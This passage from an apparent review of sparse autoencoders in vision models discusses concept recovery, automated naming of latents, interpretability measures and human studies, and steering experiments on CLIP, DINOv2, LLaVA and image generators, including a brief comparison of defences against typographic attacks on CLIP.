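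Labels also influenced the result through the choice of autoencoder and layer. The researchers tried 24 combinations of learning rate and sparsity penalty and reported the autoencoder whose latents best fitted the ADE20K training labels. They chose the layer in the same way, and coverage depended heavily on it, rising from 8% in layer 14 to 45% in layer 24 for the Matryoshka autoencoders. Someone exploring data without labels could not choose settings this way and would probably find fewer of the concepts.

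More than half the classes had no latent that reached the low threshold of 0.3. DINOv3 may not represent those objects separately, or the autoencoder may have missed them or split them among many latents. An ordinary probe on the full activations could test whether DINOv3 represents them separately. Coverage was 25% for a DINOv3 with 22 million parameters and 43% for one with 86 million.

### Fish, aircraft and medical scans

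In a later test closer to scientific use, Stevens and his co-authors trained Matryoshka autoencoders on DINOv3's activations for about 56,000 photographs of fish. They tested the latents on 4,600 other photographs in which people had marked ten body parts. Nine of the ten parts, including the head, the eye and the dorsal fin, had a latent that reached the threshold. Average precision was 0.61, almost twice as high as for ADE20K, and purity was 93%.

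The fish photographs resemble one another more than ADE20K's scenes do, which probably made the task easier and may also have allowed shortcuts. Fel and colleagues had found latents in DINOv2 that track whether a patch is at the left or right of the picture. If most of the fish face the same way, a latent for "left side" could look like a head detector. Testing the same latents on mirrored photographs would show whether this happened.

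The autoencoder recovered common parts more reliably than rare ones. A body part that biologists have not yet described is likely to be rarer or subtler than a head, so the method may do worst at finding undescribed parts, where scientists need it most. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* suggests collecting more data, deliberately sampling rare cases or designing autoencoders that learn rare structures better.

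Results from a specialised classifier were less clear. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) studied a convolutional network that sorted aircraft into 70 families with 92% accuracy. Sharma trained an autoencoder with 8,192 latents on activations from the network's last stage, which produced 49 activations of 768 numbers for each picture. Sharma then ranked the latents by how strongly they responded to their top 50 patches, examined the first 100, and selected eight that seemed interpretable. These eight responded to parts such as landing gear, cabin windows, the struts between a biplane's wings and the fairings that cover the flap mechanism.

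None of the eight latents responded only to a single part. A latent for rear landing gear also responded to engines, and all of its top 50 patches came from Boeing 737s. Two latents responded to windows, one mainly on business jets and the other on airliners. This mixing of parts with aircraft types may reflect the classifier's task, since windows help it mostly as clues to the type. It could also come from the autoencoder, which explained 99.8% of the variance, a level that is easiest to reach with many active latents. Sharma chose these eight partly because they were interpretable, so the average latent is probably harder to interpret.

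Biologists and doctors have begun to put the method to practical use. *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* (2026) uses ReLU autoencoders to describe the physical traits of organisms in pictures. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) tests whether anatomical and clinical concepts emerge in medical image models trained without labels. It also uses a language model to match a doctor's written query to latents, which are then used to retrieve relevant scans. Doctors can only search for things they can name, so this application depends on latents that people recognise.

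### Discovery or recovery?

A "discovery" can be a new fact about the world, a new concept or a new fact about a model. None of these studies reports a new fact about the world. The fish study explicitly presents its results as a validation of the method and claims no new biology. Its tests could not have revealed any, because they gave credit only for finding body parts that experts had already marked.

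The method has, however, produced some new facts about models. Gorton's work was the first to show that mixed3b distinguishes the missing curve orientations. The contrast between CLIP and DINOv2 would also be new if a probe confirmed it. Neither finding is trivial, even though both use familiar concepts. Similarly, an auditor learns something important by finding that a model has a latent for nationality.

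The evidence that the method finds new concepts is the weakest. A useful comparison is the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, which researchers found by examining individual neurons. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* shows that they can respond even where there is no object edge, so they are not just boundary detectors. Fel and colleagues describe what may be the nearest equivalent from an autoencoder, a group of DINOv2 latents that are active everywhere except on the main object. Few people would have thought to test for that concept. It would help to know whether any of DINOv2's neurons respond the same way, because if they do, researchers could have found the concept without an autoencoder.

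The way researchers choose examples may hide other new concepts. Someone browsing Daujotas's 58,000 live latents will notice the one for "two of something" and skip the ones that make no sense. Stevens and his co-authors likewise found the early latents of their Matryoshka autoencoders more "interesting", an impression they call anecdotal. Published examples are therefore mostly latents that somebody recognised, so the method may look more interpretable, and less able to find new concepts, than it is. A random sample of latents would give a fairer picture if researchers also reported the ones that nobody could name.

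## Whether people can recognise the features

To report which latents nobody can name, researchers need to try naming latents without first picking out the interesting ones, and they need to tell good names from bad. Looking by hand through the pictures that most strongly activate each latent takes too long when there are tens of thousands of latents, so researchers increasingly use language models to name them. But a language model will write a fluent description of almost any set of pictures, so researchers need to test each name.

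### Predicting activations from a name

If a name is right, someone who knows only the name should be able to predict how strongly the latent responds to new pictures. Researchers at OpenAI used this idea on neurons in language models, and Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it to images in September 2026. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Divide each picture into a grid of 4 × 4 squares and have a captioning model describe each square.
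2. Show a language model the captions from five pictures that strongly activate the latent, along with the latent's strength in each square on a scale from 0 to 10. Ask it what the active squares have in common.
3. Give the language model its own description and the captions from ten other pictures, five that strongly activate the latent and five random ones. Ask it to predict the latent's strength in every square.
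4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

The language model described one latent as responding mainly to green vegetation, and the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with the latent's actual strengths. For one autoencoder, the average correlation over 100 latents was 0.35. Shuffling the captions lowered this average to about −0.01, so the score depends on what the squares show.

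Chiaburu and colleagues tested whether the score matches human judgement by giving people the same task, with the pictures themselves instead of captions and a simpler scale from 0 to 2. They analysed 16 participants' answers. Across 14 pictures, the language model's scores and the average human scores had a correlation of 0.62. With so few pictures, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true relationship could be weak or very strong. The study covered only two latents, for branches and for water, and most participants named each correctly, so it provides little evidence about latents that people find puzzling.

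The language model also predicted better than people, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. A high score therefore shows that a language model can use the name, but people may find the name less useful.

The procedure works best for latents that respond to something in a small area. Each caption describes a sixteenth of the picture, and the captioning model is instructed to concentrate on texture, shape and colour. A latent for "two of something" or for the lighting of a whole scene would probably score badly even if people could recognise it easily.

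### When several names fit the same pictures

Random pictures make the prediction task fairly easy, because even a vague name like "birds" separates pictures of birds from pictures of trucks. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) made the test harder by choosing pairs of pictures that had similar representations in the image encoder but differed greatly in how strongly they activated a given latent. An AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, then had to pick the picture that activated the latent more. Guessing would be right half the time.

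The table shows the range of accuracy for latents from two encoders, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. Three of the data sets contain only birds or only cars.

| What the AI model knew about the latent | Birds and cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| a written description | 59–63% | 71–74% |
| pictures that strongly activate it | 61–67% | 72–75% |
| those, plus pictures that activate it weakly | 68–73% | 74–77% |
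| all of these, plus edited pictures | 69–75% | 74–76% |

For birds and cars, an AI model using its own written descriptions did only about ten percentage points better than guessing. Gu and colleagues had also removed latents that often responded to the background, which left a relatively favourable set. A name like "pale tail feathers" may sound precise without capturing what distinguishes one bird picture from another.

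The edited pictures help to separate properties that usually occur together. Gu and colleagues raised or lowered a latent's strength in the encoder's activations, then decoded the result into a picture. For one latent, the top pictures did not show whether it responded to the tail's colour, the tail's position or the bird's flight. Raising its strength turned the tail bright white, which suggested that it responded to colour. The edits improved accuracy in seven of eight comparisons, but usually by less than two points. They are also not fully reliable, since steering a patch latent moved its measured response in the intended direction only 64% of the time.

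### Asking a model what it sees in a blank picture

Top pictures can mislead in another way, because a latent for the background may activate most strongly on pictures with an eye-catching animal in front. To avoid this, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) did not use top pictures in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*. They used Gemma 3, in which an image encoder passes its output to a language model. They gave the encoder a plain white picture, added one latent's direction to the activations at every position in a middle layer, and asked the language model to describe the picture.

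For one latent, a language model described a bird on a blossoming branch when shown the top pictures, but thin, tangled branches with small dark berries when shown the white picture. Ferrando and colleagues examined 300 latents for which the two methods differed most in how well their names matched the active areas. In 125 cases, the model named something in the background when shown the white picture but an animal when shown the top pictures, even though a coloured overlay showed where the latent was active. Hiding everything outside the active area reduced the number of such cases to 23 but made the names worse on a broader test, presumably because context often helps.

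For that broader test, they had an image generator draw pictures from each name and checked whether these activated the latent more than random photographs did. The AUC was 0.68 for names from the white picture, 0.79 for names from top pictures with the overlay, and 0.84 for names from both together. The white-picture names beat names produced with random directions, so they contain information about the latent. They also improved as the language model grew from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters, which suggests newer models would do better still.

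Ferrando and colleagues then chose the best name for each of the 7,690 live latents and discarded the latents whose names fell below minimum scores on two tests. About 5,000 remained, so roughly a third of the live latents had no acceptable name, though that share depends on the minimum scores chosen. The discarded latents may be meaningless, or they may represent something that the language model could not describe.

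Searchable names also help researchers compare models. Earlier researchers had identified latents for depth and perspective that they believed only DINOv2 had. Searching the names turned up apparent counterparts in Gemma's encoder, which Ferrando and colleagues describe as anecdotal evidence. The example is a reason to be cautious about claims that a model lacks a concept, such as the claim that DINOv2 has no concept of Brazil, because a latent is easy to miss in a large dictionary.

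### Measuring how alike the pictures are

Another way to judge a latent is to ignore its name and measure whether the pictures that activate it resemble one another. Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, call their version the monosemanticity score:

MS = Σ *r*ₙₘ*s*ₙₘ / Σ *r*ₙₘ

Both sums run over all pairs of different pictures *n* and *m*. The similarity of the two pictures, according to a separate encoder such as DINOv2, is *s*ₙₘ. The weight *r*ₙₘ is the product of the latent's strengths on the two pictures, after rescaling all its strengths to run from 0 to 1. Pairs in which both pictures activate the latent strongly therefore count most.

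Suppose two photographs of koalas have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to a photograph of a bus. A latent with strengths of 1 and 0.8 on the koalas and 0 on everything else scores 0.9, because only the pair of koalas has any weight. If its strength on the bus is 0.5 instead, the three pairs have weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, and the score drops to 0.48.

To compare the score with human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people on Amazon Mechanical Turk two sets of pictures, each from a different unit, and asked which set was more focused on a single thing. The study had 71 participants and 1,000 questions, each answered three times. The majority answer agreed with the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and rose to 100% when they differed by more than 0.8. The score is therefore good at separating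 very coherent sets from very mixed ones, but poor at ranking sets with similar scores. The study tested only whether people see a resemblance, because participants never had to name what the pictures shared.

Pach and colleagues also compared latents with the coordinates of CLIP's activations, which they call neurons. The best neuron in each layer scored only 0.01, while the best latents scored at least 0.57, and 1.00 in the largest dictionaries. A latent that is active on only two nearly identical pictures would also score close to 1, so the best scores in a huge dictionary mean little. A fairer comparison used an autoencoder with as many latents as the layer had neurons, and about 90% of its latents still scored higher.

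The rescaling step probably accounts for part of this gap. For example, a neuron's values might range from −4 to 4, with its top 100 pictures out of 10,000 all showing koalas and its value on the rest about 0. Rescaling turns that 0 into 0.5, so every pair of the other pictures gets a weight of 0.25. About 49 million such pairs outweigh the 4,950 pairs of koalas, so the score is close to the average similarity of random pictures, even though anyone looking at the top pictures would say "koala". Latents avoid this problem because they are exactly zero on most pictures.

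These coordinates, which come from the residual stream and CLIP's final output, are also not the MLP neurons that Cammarata considers readable.

### Checking latents against people's labels

A good measure of interpretability should at least distinguish a trained autoencoder from one with random weights. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found that the average monosemanticity score hardly distinguishes them. One likely reason is that similar pictures have similar activations, so even a random direction tends to select pictures that look alike. Pach and colleagues designed the score for individual latents, and averaging it over a whole dictionary may hide differences between the best latents. Still, the result suggests that some of the advantage of latents over neurons comes from sparsity rather than from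 learning the right directions.

Klotz and colleagues compared latents with labels people had already attached to pictures. The CUB collection has labels for 312 bird attributes, such as wing colour or belly pattern, and the COCO collection has labels for the objects in everyday scenes. For each attribute, they looked for the latents whose activity best matched the label, ignoring how strong the activity was.

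A single attribute may be split between several latents, so the method also builds small groups of latents. Suppose six pictures show birds with striped bellies. Latent A is active on four of them, latent B on three of the same four, and latent C on the other two, and none is active on anything else. A is the best single match and B the second best, but B covers no pictures that A misses, while A and C together cover all six. The method picks A, removes the pictures it covers, and looks for the latent that best matches the rest, which is C. It stops when adding another latent no longer improves the match or, in the main experiments, when the group has three.

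A match can still be accidental. If birds with striped bellies usually sit on reeds, for example, a feature that seems to detect the stripes may be responding to the reeds. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. In the bird pairs, the editor changes one attribute, such as replacing a plain breast with a spotted one, and keeps the rest of the bird, its pose and the background the same. In the COCO pairs, it removes one kind of object from the scene. The researchers checked the edits with a classifier and by eye.

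Their second score measures whether the matched latents react correctly. When a plain breast becomes spotted, a latent for "spotted" should switch on (+1) and a latent for "plain" should switch off (−1). Subtracting the second number from the first gives 2 for a perfect reaction and 0 for none. For untrained autoencoders and random activations, this score dropped almost to zero, and the matching score also dropped clearly. Of the three existing measures the researchers tested, one barely distinguished trained from untrained autoencoders, another distinguished them only on COCO, and the third gave the untrained autoencoder a higher score.

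### Why moderate dictionaries did best

Klotz and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 128 and 4,096 latents on embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2. Autoencoders with more latents match more labels by chance, so the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. With CLIP embeddings of birds, the matching score then peaked at 512 latents for BatchTopK and at 256 for Matryoshka. For TopK, it kept rising until 2,048, but the reaction to edited pictures peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, most designs reacted best to edited pictures with about 512 to 1,024 latents. Matryoshka kept improving up to 2,048, though its scores were lower overall.

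The TopK result shows why the edited pictures are useful. Having more latents to choose from makes it easier to find one that is active on the right pictures for the wrong reason. Larger dictionaries may also split an attribute into more pieces than a group of three latents can cover, and so score lower because they are more detailed than the labels.

A "moderate" dictionary here is very small compared with those in other work, which often have tens of thousands of latents. The bird collection has only about 12,000 pictures, and larger collections may well support larger dictionaries. The best size for matching a list of familiar attributes may also be too small for finding unfamiliar ones, since a latent with no corresponding label does not raise the score.

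All the autoencoders matched the labels less well than ordinary probes trained on the same embeddings, so the embeddings contain information about these attributes that the autoencoders do not isolate in a few latents. Klotz and colleagues note that their method also depends on the quality of the labels. If annotators often overlooked striped bellies, a latent that detected striped bellies perfectly would look unreliable.

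### Measures that disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues compared seven measures used to evaluate dictionaries, including explained variance, sparsity, the monosemanticity score and their own prediction-based score, across 27 combinations of data set, image encoder and autoencoder design. Most pairs of measures were at best moderately correlated, and the two meant to capture interpretability directly, monosemanticity and prediction, showed no clear relationship. This weak agreement suggests that the measures do not all reflect how understandable a dictionary is.

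Whether latents or neurons look better can depend on the measure. On DINOv2's final activations for bird pictures, the latents had a higher average prediction score than the original coordinates (0.35 against 0.28) but a lower monosemanticity score (0.050 against 0.060).

However, Chiaburu and colleagues calculated the monosemanticity scores in this comparison differently from the definition above, dividing by the number of pairs of pictures instead of the sum of the weights. The formula in an earlier version of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* does the same. A latent that is active on few pictures then gets a tiny score however alike those pictures are, which at least partly explains why their scores never exceeded 0.11. In all nine combinations of encoder and data set, the design with the most active latents scored highest and the sparsest design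 scored lowest, as expected from a measure that rewards frequent activity. The disagreement between monosemanticity and prediction is therefore weaker evidence against the score of Pach and colleagues than it seems.

The prediction-based scores are still informative without that comparison. Every autoencoder explained at least 89% of the variance, but the average prediction scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The TopK versions scored lowest in all nine combinations. The matching-pursuit versions, by far the sparsest with at most 100 active latents per patch, scored highest in six. This fits the view that dictionaries need to be sparse to be readable, but the ReLU versions were even less sparse than the TopK versions and still scored higher, so sparsity was not the only factor.

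### Are more capable models easier to read?

In the largest of these human studies, *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) compared two vision transformers trained on labelled pictures with four foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on broad data. They trained a TopK autoencoder on each model and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

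Colin and colleagues began by showing that a common test in earlier studies was flawed. In that test, people see pictures that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new pictures activates it more. The researchers replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should then have been right 50% of the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another. The weakly activating pictures showed them what the unit does not respond to, so they could rule out an answer. A similar shortcut may explain part of the benefit that Gu and colleagues found from showing weakly activating pictures.

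In the new study, people saw nine pictures that strongly activated a latent, maps of where it was active, and a synthesised image. Some then clicked where they expected the latent to be active in a new picture. A click on a spot with average activation scores 50, and a click on the most active spot scores 100. Others described the latent in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A language encoder then measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same latent were.

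| Model | Trained on | Clicking score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labelled pictures | 86.0 | 0.52 | 3.6 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | labelled pictures | 80.3 | 0.49 | 3.4 |
| CLIP | captions | 79.7 | 0.44 | 3.5 |
| DINOv3 | pictures alone | 79.6 | 0.46 | 3.4 |
| SigLIP | captions | 71.4 | 0.44 | 3.4 |
| DINOv2 | pictures alone | 71.0 | 0.43 | 3.7 |

The latents of all four foundation models were harder to interpret than those of ViT-B, the supervised model of similar size. People were most confident about DINOv2's latents, even though they clicked least accurately for that model and agreed least about what its latents meant. This is a reason to distrust the impression that a latent obviously represents something, which many published examples rely on.

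The comparison may favour the supervised models, however. They learned from categories that people had defined, so their latents are more likely to match categories people can name. Colin and colleagues also chose the latents that mattered most for recognising ImageNet classes, and a foundation model's latents for other things may be more readable. A low score could also come from the autoencoder rather than the model it describes.

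Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between readability and performance on classification, outlining objects or grouping the parts of an object. With only six models, this is weak evidence of no relationship, because even a correlation of −0.77, between performance at outlining objects and how well people's descriptions fitted the pictures, was not significant. The results do not suggest that better models are easier to read, and they do not rule out that better models are harder to read.

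Two other properties did correlate with readability. Models scored higher if their latents were active in small, well-defined areas, or if they grouped things into broad categories much as people do. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on the clicking task. These correlations also rest on six models and come from a longer list of properties, so some may be due to chance.

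Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features that people cannot readily understand. But there is a more ordinary explanation for at least the clicking scores. Even someone who understands a latent for the lighting of a whole scene would find it hard to point to.

### A name does not show that the model uses the latent

People may recognise a latent that makes no difference to the model's output. Sharma points out that a coherent set of top pictures for an aircraft latent does not show that the latent influences the classifier. Pach and colleagues found that some latents reliably detect something but have no clear effect when their strength is changed. Their latent for golden retrievers did affect a connected language model, but it could make the model mention any dog, so the name that fits the pictures was too narrow for the latent's effect.

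Conversely, a model may rely heavily on a latent that nobody can describe. Colin and colleagues made such latents harder to miss by first selecting latents for their estimated importance, then testing whether people understood them. But they estimated importance for a classifier they had trained on top of each model, so a latent could matter there without mattering in the model's other uses.

Even the edited pictures of Klotz and colleagues don't show whether the model uses a latent, because they change the model's input rather than the latent directly. A latent may switch on every time a bird's breast becomes spotted even if no later layer uses that information. Testing this requires changing the latent itself while the model runs.

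## Whether changing a feature changes what the model does

Researchers test whether a model uses a latent by changing the latent's strength while the model runs and comparing the new output with the original. They call this steering.

### How steering works

Stevens and colleagues used the following procedure on CLIP and DINOv2:

1. Run a picture through the model up to the autoencoder's layer and record the activation *x*.
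2. Encode *x* as latent strengths *z*, then decode these into the reconstruction *x̂*.
3. Calculate the reconstruction error, *e* = *x* − *x̂*.
4. Change the strength of one latent, for example from 3 to 0.
5. Decode the new strengths and add *e* back.
6. Pass the result to the rest of the model and compare the outputs.

The decoder only adds up directions, so the unchanged latents cancel out. The new activation is

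*x′* = *x* + (*z′*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)*d*ᵢ

where *d*ᵢ is the direction of the changed latent. Steering therefore just adds or subtracts some amount of one direction.

Adding the error back preserves whatever the autoencoder missed. In the earlier example of a dog at strength 2 and a car at strength 1, the activation was (0.87, 1.50). The autoencoder reconstructed it as a dog at 1.5 and missed the car. Setting the dog latent to zero without adding the error back would leave (0, 0), which loses the car. Adding it back gives (−0.43, 0.75), which the next layer would read as a car at 0.75 and no dog.

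### What a change in the output can show

Suppose a latent responds to blue feathers. If removing it changes the model's prediction for a picture of a blue jay, the model was using something along the latent's direction. The pictures that activate the latent most strongly can't show this on their own. But a large change to the activation along almost any direction affects the model's output in some way. It can also move the activation far from anything a real picture would produce, and the model's behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works.

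Steering experiments therefore need comparisons. Steering equally strongly along a random direction shows whether the latent's direction matters. Steering along a direction computed from labelled examples, such as the average activation for blue birds minus the average for other birds, shows whether the autoencoder was necessary. With a generator or a chatbot, the simplest alternative to steering is to ask for the change in the prompt.

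When changing a latent has no effect, the result is also hard to interpret, because the same information may be carried by other latents or by the reconstruction error, which the procedure adds back.

### Pushing CLIP towards a word

Joseph and colleagues measured how many latents can steer CLIP. They recorded the probability CLIP assigned to each of 5,000 words for a picture, then set one latent to a high strength on every patch and measured how the probabilities changed. Their steerability score is based on the squared changes in probability. It is about 1 if this moves all the probability to one word, and about 1/*n* if it spreads the probability evenly over *n* words. They called a latent steerable if it scored above 0.10, roughly the score for an even spread over ten words.

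Of 12,000 latents from a late layer, 1,322 (11%) were steerable, and the share was typically 10–15% in CLIP's deeper layers. About 100 of the 1,322 moved essentially all the probability to a single word, such as "dragon". The latents that weren't steerable had almost no effect or spread the probability over hundreds or thousands of words. They may not influence CLIP's output, or they may work only in combination with others. The word list may also lack the right word. One latent raised the probability of "sand", "desert" and "beach" without concentrating it on any one of them.

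A similar share of neurons was steerable. In a sample of a quarter of the latents and a quarter of the neurons, the latents reached about 550 of the 5,000 words and the neurons about 50. The latents reached more words because there were more of them, though Joseph and colleagues see the difference as a major advantage for latents. The layer has 49,152 latents and 768 neurons, so the sample contained 64 times as many latents as neurons, but the latents reached only 11 times as many words. On average, each neuron reached more words than each latent. The neurons here are coordinates of the residual stream, and even defenders of neurons do not expect these coordinates to be meaningful.

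Joseph and colleagues also steered very strongly. They used a strength of 150 because higher values made no further difference, which suggests that the added direction had overwhelmed the information from the image. At that strength, a random direction might also push CLIP towards a few words. They compared latents with neurons in this experiment, but not with random directions.

### Removing a misleading cue

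Joseph and colleagues used random controls when trying to correct CLIP's mistakes. In one task, CLIP classified celebrity portraits by gender, and blond hair misled it. In another, it distinguished waterbirds from landbirds in pictures that combined birds with land or water backgrounds. The researchers looked for latents that were stronger on average when the misleading cue was present, and set them to zero.

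The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the group of pictures that CLIP handled worst. Each figure is the best result from any layer, provided accuracy in the other groups fell by no more than four points.

| Set to zero | Portraits | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.8 | 22.4 |
| Random latents | 78.9 | 22.6 |
| Neurons that respond to the cue | 80.6 | 22.4 |
| Latents that respond to the cue | 86.7 | 36.6 |

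The random latents made almost no difference, so the choice of latents clearly mattered. Overall accuracy also rose slightly in the best runs. But the portrait scores change in steps of 1/180, which implies that the worst group had only 180 pictures and that the latents corrected 16 of them. The researchers also tried several autoencoders per layer, which gave the latents more chances to score well. Under a stricter rule that chose latents to improve both overall accuracy and the worst group, the best results were 81.1% and 24.6%.

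The researchers needed labels for blond hair and backgrounds to choose the latents. With the same labels, they could have calculated a direction for each cue and removed that direction without an autoencoder. They did not report comparing the two methods, so the experiment shows that these latents affect what CLIP does, but not that using them is the best way to correct it.

Joseph and colleagues compared switching off latents with a specialised defence against typographic attacks, which exploit CLIP's ability to read. Writing "tiger" on a photograph of something else can make CLIP classify the photograph as a tiger. They found latents that respond to such writing and set 495 of them, about 1% of the dictionary, to zero. The specialised defence, Defense-Prefix, learns an extra token that goes before each class name and leaves the image encoder unchanged. The table shows accuracy on three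 collections of attacked pictures.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska et al. |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Removing latents | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Removing latents worked about as well as Defense-Prefix on two collections and somewhat worse on the third. Using both together did best or tied for best on all three. Removing the latents lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. This is one of the better practical results for autoencoders in image models, because the comparison was with a method designed for the problem, and combining the two improved on that method.

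### Blue jays and sand

Stevens and colleagues looked at individual pictures instead. In a photograph that CLIP classified as a blue jay, they selected patches on the bird's wing, where the autoencoder's most active latent seemed to represent blue feathers. When they reduced its strength, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. This is more convincing than a change to some unrelated label, because an arbitrary change to the latents would be unlikely to produce a label that fits the loss of blue so well.

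Stevens and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to label each patch of a picture from DINOv2's activations. When they suppressed a "sand" latent in every patch, not only the sandy ones, the classifier relabelled the sand as "earth, ground" and "water", and its labels for the rest of the picture stayed almost the same. They take this as evidence that the latents work independently of one another. But part of the result follows from the procedure, because setting a latent to zero does nothing to patches where it was already zero. Those patches could change only through information from their neighbours.

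The evidence consists of selected examples. Stevens and colleagues argue that an interactive tool has advantages over automated scores because users can edit patches of their choice to test their own hypotheses. But they did not compare these edits with edits along random latents or a probe's direction for sand, so it is hard to judge how often such edits work or whether they need an autoencoder.

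### Changing what LLaVA reports

LLaVA is a language model that receives pictures through CLIP's image encoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues changed latents in the encoder and left the language model unchanged. They gave LLaVA a blank white picture and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the value of a latent for pencils, the poem began to mention a pencil's attributes and eventually described only pencils.

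For a broader test, they compared 100 latents with difference-in-means, a standard method that subtracts the average activation of one group of examples from that of another. They tested inserting a concept by giving LLaVA ten varied requests, such as inventing a new holiday, and tested suppressing one by asking it to describe pictures. Another language model judged the answers.

| Result | Latents | Difference-in-means |
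|---|---|---|
| Inserted the concept | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Still followed the request | 85.8% | 66.2% |
| Both | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| Suppressed the concept | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| Still described unrelated pictures correctly | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| Both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

Steering with the latents did much less damage to the rest of the answer than difference-in-means did. But this result may depend on the steering strengths used, since weaker steering with difference-in-means might have inserted the concept less often and preserved more of the answer. Results at several strengths would show whether it depends on strength. The concepts also came from the autoencoder's own latents, which favours the autoencoder, because a user who starts with a concept may find no latent for it.

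Pach and colleagues also tested the first 1,000 latents in the dictionary, without selecting ones that worked well. They raised each latent while LLaVA described a white picture in one word, then used CLIP to measure how similar the word was to the pictures that activated the latent most. The average similarity rose from 0.212 to 0.259. This is a real but incomplete effect, since random pairs of pictures and class names scored 0.185 and correct pairs scored 0.283.

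These experiments did not add the reconstruction error back, so LLaVA also lost any information the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. They also did not test the obvious alternative of telling LLaVA to mention pencils or ignore knives. Pach and colleagues suggest that editing the encoder could filter out harmful content before it reaches the language model. Prompting may be less suitable for that purpose.

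### Using latents to restrain fine-tuning

A dictionary can also limit how a model changes during fine-tuning, or further training. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raises its accuracy there but tends to make it worse on unusual pictures, such as sketches and artworks. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, tried to prevent this with two penalties. One applied when a picture activated latents that it had not activated before fine-tuning, and the other applied to changes that the dictionary could not express.

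They compared this with two simpler penalties. One discouraged any change to CLIP's final activation, and the other restricted changes to a fixed set of directions from principal component analysis. The last column shows average accuracy on four collections of unusual or newly gathered pictures.

| Method | ImageNet | Other collections |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% |
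| Penalty on any change | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| Penalty based on principal components | 82.6% | 64.5% |
| Penalty based on latents | 82.9% | 64.6% |

Almost all the benefit came from keeping the activations close to the originals, which does not require an autoencoder. Morelli and colleagues call the additional gain from using one marginal. The difference was larger on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs, where the latent-based penalty scored 38.1 on unfamiliar data and the penalty on any change scored 34.7. But the latent-based penalty's score varied by 1.6 points between runs, and the two methods tied on a set of satellite images.

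The latents made the changes from fine-tuning easier to inspect. In one case, CLIP had mistaken a pirate ship for a schooner, another kind of sailing ship. Fine-tuning made the "pirate ship" latent stronger than the "schooner" latent, though both stayed active. This comparison shows how CLIP's activation changed, but it doesn't test whether these latents caused the correct answer.

### Steering image generators from the input

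With an image generator, researchers can see the effect of an edit directly in the picture. They can edit either the generator's input or its internal computations.

Daujotas (2024) changed latents in a CLIP embedding and passed the result to Kandinsky, a generator that accepts such embeddings as input. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) point out in *One-Step is Enough* that this allowed him to manipulate pictures in interpretable ways, but that working inside a generator gives finer control. An embedding describes the whole picture, so an edit to it cannot target one location or one stage of the computation.

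Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, steered Stable Diffusion at an earlier point, in the part that reads the prompt. Their latents could add sunglasses, make a person elderly or turn a picture into anime. They used CLIP to compare 100 steered pictures with text. The pictures had a similarity of 0.216 to the original prompt, down from 0.264 without steering, and 0.228 to the prompt with the latent's keyword added. Steering therefore moved the pictures away from the original prompt by much more than it moved them towards the keyword. Without the unsteered pictures' similarity to the longer prompt, it is also unclear how much of the 0.012 difference between the two prompts came from steering.

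Anyone who wants sunglasses in an image can add the word "sunglasses" to the prompt, but Olson and colleagues did not test this alternative. They found Stable Diffusion 3.5 much harder to steer, which they attribute to its three separate text encoders.

### What the blocks of SDXL Turbo do

Surkov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion that can make a picture in a single step. They trained a separate autoencoder for each of four groups of layers, called blocks, using what the block adds to the activation at each position. Their main dictionaries had 5,120 latents, with 160 active at a time. To steer the model, they added a latent's direction only at chosen positions, which lets a user add a concept to part of the picture. Latents learned from single-step generation also worked when the model used four steps, and in the original, slower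 model.

The four blocks seem to have different roles. The block down.2.1 mainly determines the composition, up.0.0 adds details, and up.0.1 adds colour, texture and style. The researchers could not clearly work out what mid.0 does. In a demonstration described on the project's website, *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, they left the prompt empty and switched off every latent except one. Latents from down.2.1 still produced meaningful pictures, whereas those from up.0.1 produced textures.

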